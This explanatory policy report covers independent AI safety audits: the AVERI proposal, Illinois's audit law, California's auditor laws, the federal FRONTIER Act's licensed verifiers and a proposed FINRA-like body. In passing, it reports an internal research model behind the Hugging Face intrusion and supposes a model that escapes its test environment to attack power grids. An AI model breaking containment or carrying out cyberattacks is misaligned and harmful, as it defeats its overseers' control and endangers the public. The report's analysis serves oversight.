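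Under the AVERI proposal, auditors would write their own private tests and decide what counts as success before seeing any results. Companies would promise not to train models on the questions. These rules make cheating harder, but a test can still measure the wrong thing even if nobody cheats. The stronger reply to doubts about testing is that a company-wide audit does not rely on tests alone. An auditor can find out whether managers ignored their own release rules even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous the model is.

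Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the model version, safety settings and form of release to which it applies. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or be marked for review. Auditors would reassess slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for daily changes. But experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. The threshold must be high enough for auditors to finish their work, but low enough that customers don't rely on a certificate for a system that has since changed significantly.

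Secrecy is harder to resolve. Outside testers usually work under private contracts, and some companies do not name them. Privacy law and export controls can also prevent an auditor from seeing certain data. Under AVERI's plan, the board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. METR's note on OpenAI's redactions served a similar purpose. Readers still have to trust the auditor's judgement of material they cannot see, which makes the auditor's independence from the company more important.

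### Too few auditors, and the question of who pays

Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. When the paper appeared, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Demand for these assessments could soon exceed supply. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

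Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists, for example in biological weapons, and take responsibility for their work. They also want to train academics and introduce professional accreditation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examined training and certification as ways to make AI assurance a profession. Building the profession would take time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if governments demand more audits than the field can supply, auditors will cut corners. Small audit firms may also avoid the riskiest models because they could not afford a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour some legal protection for careful auditors, provided that victims still have someone to sue.

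Charitable donors and the AI companies themselves now pay for assessments. The paper's appendix on payment warns of the conflict of interest when companies pay their own auditors. It suggests other payers, such as insurers, large business customers, or a fund run by a regulator or financed by an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these models because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

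In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors would find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few developers. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would bar only lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they audit, and would require other auditors to disclose theirs.

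METR's inquiry shows that an auditor can depend on a company without taking a fee, because it needs the company's permission to return. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, an independence standard that the AVERI paper draws on, cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage and overlooks evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include AVERI and METR. Brundage and colleagues go beyond AEF-1 on evaluators' jobs, with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. But companies can still use future access as leverage as long as they can decide whether to admit an auditor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, would leave them that choice, because it describes outside assessments as a supplement to companies' own, for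 use "where appropriate".

### Whom the audits would protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. It could also miss the main causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. The center gives New York's narrow hiring law as an example.

AVERI's plan is strongest on the causes of risk, because its auditors would look beyond a single model. It covers some everyday harms, including emotional dependence and self-harm, which many safety rules neglect. But an audit of the developer would do little for a job applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects. Brundage and colleagues reply that separate checks on how companies use AI in particular sectors should complement their audits.

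The AVERI proposal says that audits should also benefit companies. A good result could attract customers, lower insurance premiums and help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care. These benefits are fair if the audit was thorough, but the paper warns that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. By that standard, an AAL-1 audit would be a poor basis for legal protection, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

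## Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois now requires yearly audits of the largest AI developers, though these will be narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. On 9 September, California enacted two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to hire one. Federal law could still preempt these state laws. Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

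### Whom the Illinois law covers

Illinois bill SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected.

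Each of these large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, like the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

But the framework only has to address catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Biased hiring software, emotional dependence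 on chatbots and most fraud fall outside this definition.

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The delay gives the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Act sets no deadline for the first audit reports.

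### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to follow its own framework, review the framework every year and publish a report with each new model. The company must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the details the auditor checks come from the framework. If a company commits in its framework to a test of hacking ability before every release, the auditor checks whether the company ran the test each time.

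The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The report lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the evidence they examined, and the lead auditor signs it.

To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But Illinois has adopted none of the reforms from the Gujarat experiment. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system, and it can hire a different one the following year.

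Auditors need no licence, but they must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI still lacks detailed standards of this kind, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not explicitly mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so companies and auditors may disagree about whether auditors are entitled to them. Even so, these auditors will have a legal right to evidence, whereas METR's researchers were at OpenAI only by invitation.

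### Redacted reports and fines

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Under AVERI's plan, the auditor would confirm that the public summary is fair, but Illinois does not require this.

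No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The enacted text supports this reading, since officials who ask for the report get it "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. A company might hand one over voluntarily. The Attorney General could probably also obtain one in a lawsuit, because companies must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years.

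But the Attorney General needs grounds to sue. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a promised security check on its models, and the company redacts the finding on cybersecurity grounds, officials might never learn about it. An employee could still tell them, since the Act protects staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report violations.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the audit rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making false statements, not reporting a serious incident and breaking the company's own framework. The smallest companies the audit rules cover have $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, but it leaves their other legal rights intact, so an injured person could still bring a negligence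 claim.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, which checks whether a company does what its framework says. An adequacy audit would check whether the framework is enough to keep the risk acceptably low. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to ask each new model 50 difficult questions about making biological weapons, and to add safeguards if it answers at least 45 correctly. A new model answers 44 correctly, and the company releases it without extra safeguards. The company passes its audit because the auditor confirms that staff asked all the questions, marked the answers fairly and followed the rule. The auditor does not have to consider whether a model that can answer 44 such questions correctly is safe to release.

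Now suppose a competitor uses the same questions but sets its limit at 20. Its model answers 25, and the company releases it without the promised safeguards. This company has broken its framework and could be fined, although its model answers far fewer questions about biological weapons than the first company's. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

Publication may limit this problem, because critics can compare frameworks and complain about weak ones. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, but a company that has adopted few of them could meet this requirement by saying so.

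Compliance audits are still useful because they can catch a company that drops its own safety rules to release a model sooner. Adequacy audits also need some agreement among experts on how much risk is acceptable, or the result will depend on which auditor the company picks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee also describes a June 2026 Anthropic proposal under which outside evaluators would review the rigor of a developer's risk report and say publicly whether they disagree with its main conclusions. This would give the public a second opinion, though not a pass-or-fail judgment of adequacy. A federal discussion draft from the same month went further than Illinois and would have had licensed verifiers assess whether developers' frameworks were adequate.

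### California's rules for auditors

California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. An early version of that law, SB 53, required yearly audits, but legislators removed them before it passed. They also removed audit requirements from bills on chatbots and health care, and by 1 July 2026 California had enacted no AI audit mandate. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures. The Assembly committee concluded from this that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

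SB 813 lets California recognise expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, its Government Operations Agency must set the application requirements, the criteria for approval and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the payment cannot depend on its findings.

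The 2028 deadline applies only to writing these rules, and the law sets no date for designating the first IVO. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated IVO must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors who do this work can choose whether to apply for IVO status as well.

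A registered auditor must tell the client what the audit did not cover and where access was inadequate. It must keep its evidence for ten years. It cannot audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter being audited. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

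An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company can therefore wait until the report is finished and then apply. The waiting periods in AVERI's proposal would reduce this conflict of interest. The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

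SB 813 explicitly does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing or deploying an AI system. A chatbot company in San Francisco could release a new product in 2029 without any audit under these laws. If it wanted an audit of its compliance with state law, it would have to choose a registered auditor.

California's laws may matter more if later legislation makes audits compulsory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they are a first step towards such requirements. A Virginia law (HB 797, or SB 384 according to DLA Piper) orders a study of whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have.

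### How SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits

The original version of SB 813 would have protected companies from lawsuits over injuries and property damage if they had private bodies certify their AI models and applications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Legislators reduced the legal protection as they rewrote the bill.

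| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is a defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General | The court presumes that a certified system's developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
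| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

The final law also dropped the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected in July that no seven people could know enough to set standards for so many industries. Some accounts of the law still mention a commission, including the summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Below that summary, GovBuddy reproduces the chaptered text (the final version filed with California's Secretary of State), which does not create one.

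The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the changes with a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, the family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable for negligence. After the April amendments, they could have sued the car company as usual, but would have needed evidence to overcome the presumption that the developer was careful. The amended version protected the developer much less, because people who sue for negligence have to prove carelessness anyway.

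Under the enacted law, the family can sue both companies. The developer can point to an audit as evidence of reasonable care, and the family can argue that the audit was poor or missed the problem. Courts could probably have considered an audit without this clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider good outside standards.

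### Should passing an audit protect a company?

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that companies need a reason to volunteer for audits, which cost money and may reveal embarrassing faults. A company with no legal duty to be audited may prefer to avoid it. Protection from lawsuits would be a strong incentive. When the January 2026 version of SB 813 offered no such protection, the industry group TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

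With a safe harbour, developers could also know in advance what courts will accept as reasonable care, which is now uncertain. Academics and civil society experts who supported the original bill thought that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than government agencies, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that certification with immunity would make AI safer. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Companies that use its software might avoid investigating problems so that nobody could later accuse them of causing harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards. A certifier that did a bad job could lose its designation, but the injured person would still bear the loss.

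Several consumer and technology-policy groups argued that the state should simply require safety checks, as it does for other dangerous products. Illinois requires audits for the largest developers, so it does not need to offer them legal protection as an incentive, and the Act gives them none.

The incentive argument is therefore stronger in California, where audits are still voluntary, but it depends on what the audit examines. If courts had to protect every company that passed an Illinois-style compliance audit, they would protect the developer that set its limit at 45 out of 50 questions but not its more cautious competitor. A safe harbour would need to require at least an adequacy audit, and California has not yet chosen the standards for one.

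## The FRONTIER Act and federally licensed verifiers

Neither Illinois nor California requires an auditor to judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require that judgment for the largest developers. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model, and it would override some state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

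### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company's revenue and AI spending over the past three years, including those of its affiliates, can put it in a higher tier. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

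| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

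Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but thinks these thresholds leave a loophole. A company needs an IVO only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research venture that hasn't sold anything could spend well over $10 billion without needing one. With revenue below $50 million, it would also avoid the compliance audit. King also objects that the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods allow companies to build equally capable models with less computing power.

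The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the federal auditor would have an explicit right to question staff and examine systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Illinois has no such minimum. Under the bill, a developer that promised extra safeguards only for models answering 45 of 50 questions about biological weapons might have to choose a lower threshold.

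It is unclear how much of the compliance audit officials would see. One clause entitles the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions, but another provides only for a redacted audit report.

### What the licensed verifier would judge

In an adequacy audit, an IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

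The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, with the same thresholds for a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. The IVO could read unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models the company uses only internally. The company could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to disclose any material limits on its access.

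At least every six months, the IVO would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to send this opinion to the Under Secretary. The public would get a summary and a redacted report, but the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could demand the full version, unlike officials in Illinois.

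The bill does not expressly require the company to make the recommended changes, although later regulations might. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. In its statement on the bill, Fathom objects to a system in which officials can intervene only once a catastrophe is imminent.

### From a dangerous finding to a court

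Suppose the IVO's first report is favourable, but in February the IVO discovers that a new research model can break out of its test environment and attack power stations' control systems. It concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and within seven days it must send a supplemental report explaining why its earlier finding no longer holds.

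The Secretary can ignore the referral or, after a preliminary determination, issue a provisional order. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it, but would have to explain why in writing. The order could stop the company from releasing the model, using it internally or training it further. If the Secretary served it on 1 March, the dates could run as follows:

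- 1 March: the provisional order takes effect.
- 11 March: the company asks for a hearing, on the last day it can.
- 10 April: the Secretary's 30 days to hold the hearing and decide run out.
- 12 April: the Secretary issues a final order. Without one, the provisional order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days.
- 11 July: the final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of a new finding.

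At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. But the Secretary would also decide the outcome and could choose the hearing officer. Unless the company raised a constitutional claim, no court could review the provisional order until the final order replaced it. The company might therefore have to stop work on the model for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

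After 12 April the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The final order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, not because the judge would have weighed the risk differently. The losing side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment. If the company fixed the fault, it could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

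These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, had called for legislation after an earlier federal intervention. It said officials had improvised with legally doubtful powers and given the affected company no due process. The bill would give companies a procedure, but officials who cited a different reason, such as trade policy, might still be able to restrict a model under other laws.

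The word "imminent" could cause disputes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act as soon as such a risk existed, even if the disaster might be years away. That would partly meet Fathom's objection, but a company would surely argue that "imminent" must mean more than this.

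### Who pays the verifier, and who can dismiss it

The bill does not settle either question. A very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, which King interprets as letting the developer choose one. The developer would presumably pay the IVO and could perhaps replace it after a harsh report. The bill bans result-based fees for compliance auditors but not for IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, which could close these gaps, but a later Under Secretary could reopen them.

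King expects competition to raise standards, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer may not want a strict one either, and in Gujarat, factories that chose their own auditors got false reports. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate changes that the developer failed to make. This could deter leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years before anything exposed it.

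The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and this power may be more useful. If a different IVO did these assessments, they would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to order any.

Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its own wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues wanted legal protection for careful auditors, but this immunity would also protect careless ones. Developers would not get this immunity, so victims could still sue them.

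### Finding enough verifiers

The duty to retain an IVO would begin only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with capacity. The Act would therefore not require companies to hire verifiers that do not exist, but if no applicant qualified, there would be no adequacy audits. A single licence would start the one-year countdown for every very large developer, even if that IVO could not serve them all.

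To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. King hopes to attract former engineers from major AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government AI safety institutes. The former engineers know the systems best, but some may own shares in their old employers or hope to return. IVOs could hire specialist subcontractors, which would help small organisations, but the subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

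### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's test compares two quantities that are hard to estimate. Suppose a model is likely to produce benefits worth $1 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2 trillion divided by 10,000, or $200 million, and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $2 billion and the model fails. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of ten, because they have no record of similar catastrophes to calculate it from.

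The test could also excuse a company that skips cheap precautions. In the case with a chance of 1 in 10,000, suppose a $5 million filter would halve the danger, preventing $100 million in expected losses. The model passes without the filter, so a developer that left it out could satisfy its IVO and still be negligent.

The bill also does not explain whose benefits count or how to compare them with deaths. A company's profits and its customers' savings might justify a risk to people who never use the model. Congress would in effect leave this moral choice to the IVOs and the Under Secretary, who could set minimum requirements for assessments.

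Fathom sees the single standard as a strength. It argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so Congress should set the goal and let competing verifiers improve their methods. King agrees that technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet goals set by government. Fathom makes a good case for flexible testing methods, but flexible methods don't help an IVO decide how much risk a given benefit can justify.

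### Harms that are too small or too scattered

As under the Illinois law, the calculation would exclude many harms. For example, if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in different cities over a year, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved a cyberattack by AI agents, but nothing known about it suggests it caused more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It could still have shown an IVO that a worse incident was foreseeable. OpenAI would probably also have had to report it to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, because the bill lists loss of control of a model as a serious incident, regardless of the damage.

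### What would be left to the states

The preemption clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (a similar law on frontier developers) and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

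King describes the clause as overriding "new" state laws, which might leave Illinois's audit requirement in force. But a ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, fits better with the summary's description of existing laws as the target. On that reading, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. State attorneys general could instead choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

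States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims would survive. They could also regulate deployers, protect children and set rules for their own use of AI. New York City could keep its bias audits of hiring software, which apply to employers and do not concern catastrophic risk.

The clause on incident reporting is less clearly limited, because it mentions "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring a link to catastrophe. A developer might therefore use it to challenge a state law that required reports when a chatbot encouraged an adult to commit suicide. The summary describes the whole clause as limited to catastrophic risk, which would help the state's case.

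### The broader draft, and the fight over it

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors presented greater uniformity as a main reason for the legislation. Without uniformity, a developer might face conflicting rules in different states.

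Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The dispute centred on the loss of state protections. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from both parties, representing 42 states, signed a letter against preemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a supposed federal minimum would become a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States often act first on new technologies, as Illinois did on audits, and a ceiling would prevent them from responding if the federal rules proved too weak.

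In July the sponsors narrowed preemption to the three areas. For example, a state law requiring developers to list the copyrighted books in their training data regulates development, so the June draft would probably have blocked it. The July bill would not, because the list has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

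They also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) had presented these as one of the draft's main safety requirements. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas, but employees in states without such laws would have no new protection.

The changes won over some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the July bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, its first support for a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A single federal system would spare OpenAI from meeting several states' requirements.

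### Preemption without a new law

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

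The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law in this way. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any court had settled the dispute, the state replaced the law with a weaker one. States may therefore back down even if the legal case against them is uncertain.

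### Where the bill stands

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. In November, Trahan's office proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines.

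This would answer much of the states' objection, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Illinois bases its audit requirement on revenue in a single year, while the federal bill also counts AI spending, so some companies could fall under one law and not the other. If a court compared the laws as wholes, the Illinois audits might end because the federal system is stricter overall. If it compared them company by company, some of those audits might continue.

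The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law before then. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, as Smith (2026) explains in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, so the new Congress will have about a year to decide whether to override it before developers must comply.

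## Public commissions, taskforces and an industry-funded regulator

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would assess the largest developers. Other proposals would give that work to a single standing body, or create one to supervise the auditors. The proposed bodies differ mainly in who appoints their leaders, who funds them, whether they can compel a company to give them access, and what they can order it to do.

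### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the most prominent proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It calls for a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokers and is funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA.

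FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that refuses to hand over its records, and an expelled firm loses most of its business.

Hassabis's body would start without this power. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, though Hassabis does not specify who would appoint them. Developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. Once these tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the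 leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

The review would begin only when a company planned a release, so it could miss models in internal use, like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Thirty days is also only enough time for an audit at the lowest level of AVERI's scale.

Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio objected that the idea needed a precise plan for making the voluntary tests mandatory, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

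Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week the Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but by August it had stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). An order probably could not have made the tests compulsory anyway, because the SEC's authority covers securities, not AI models.

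### FINRA's record and the trouble with industry money

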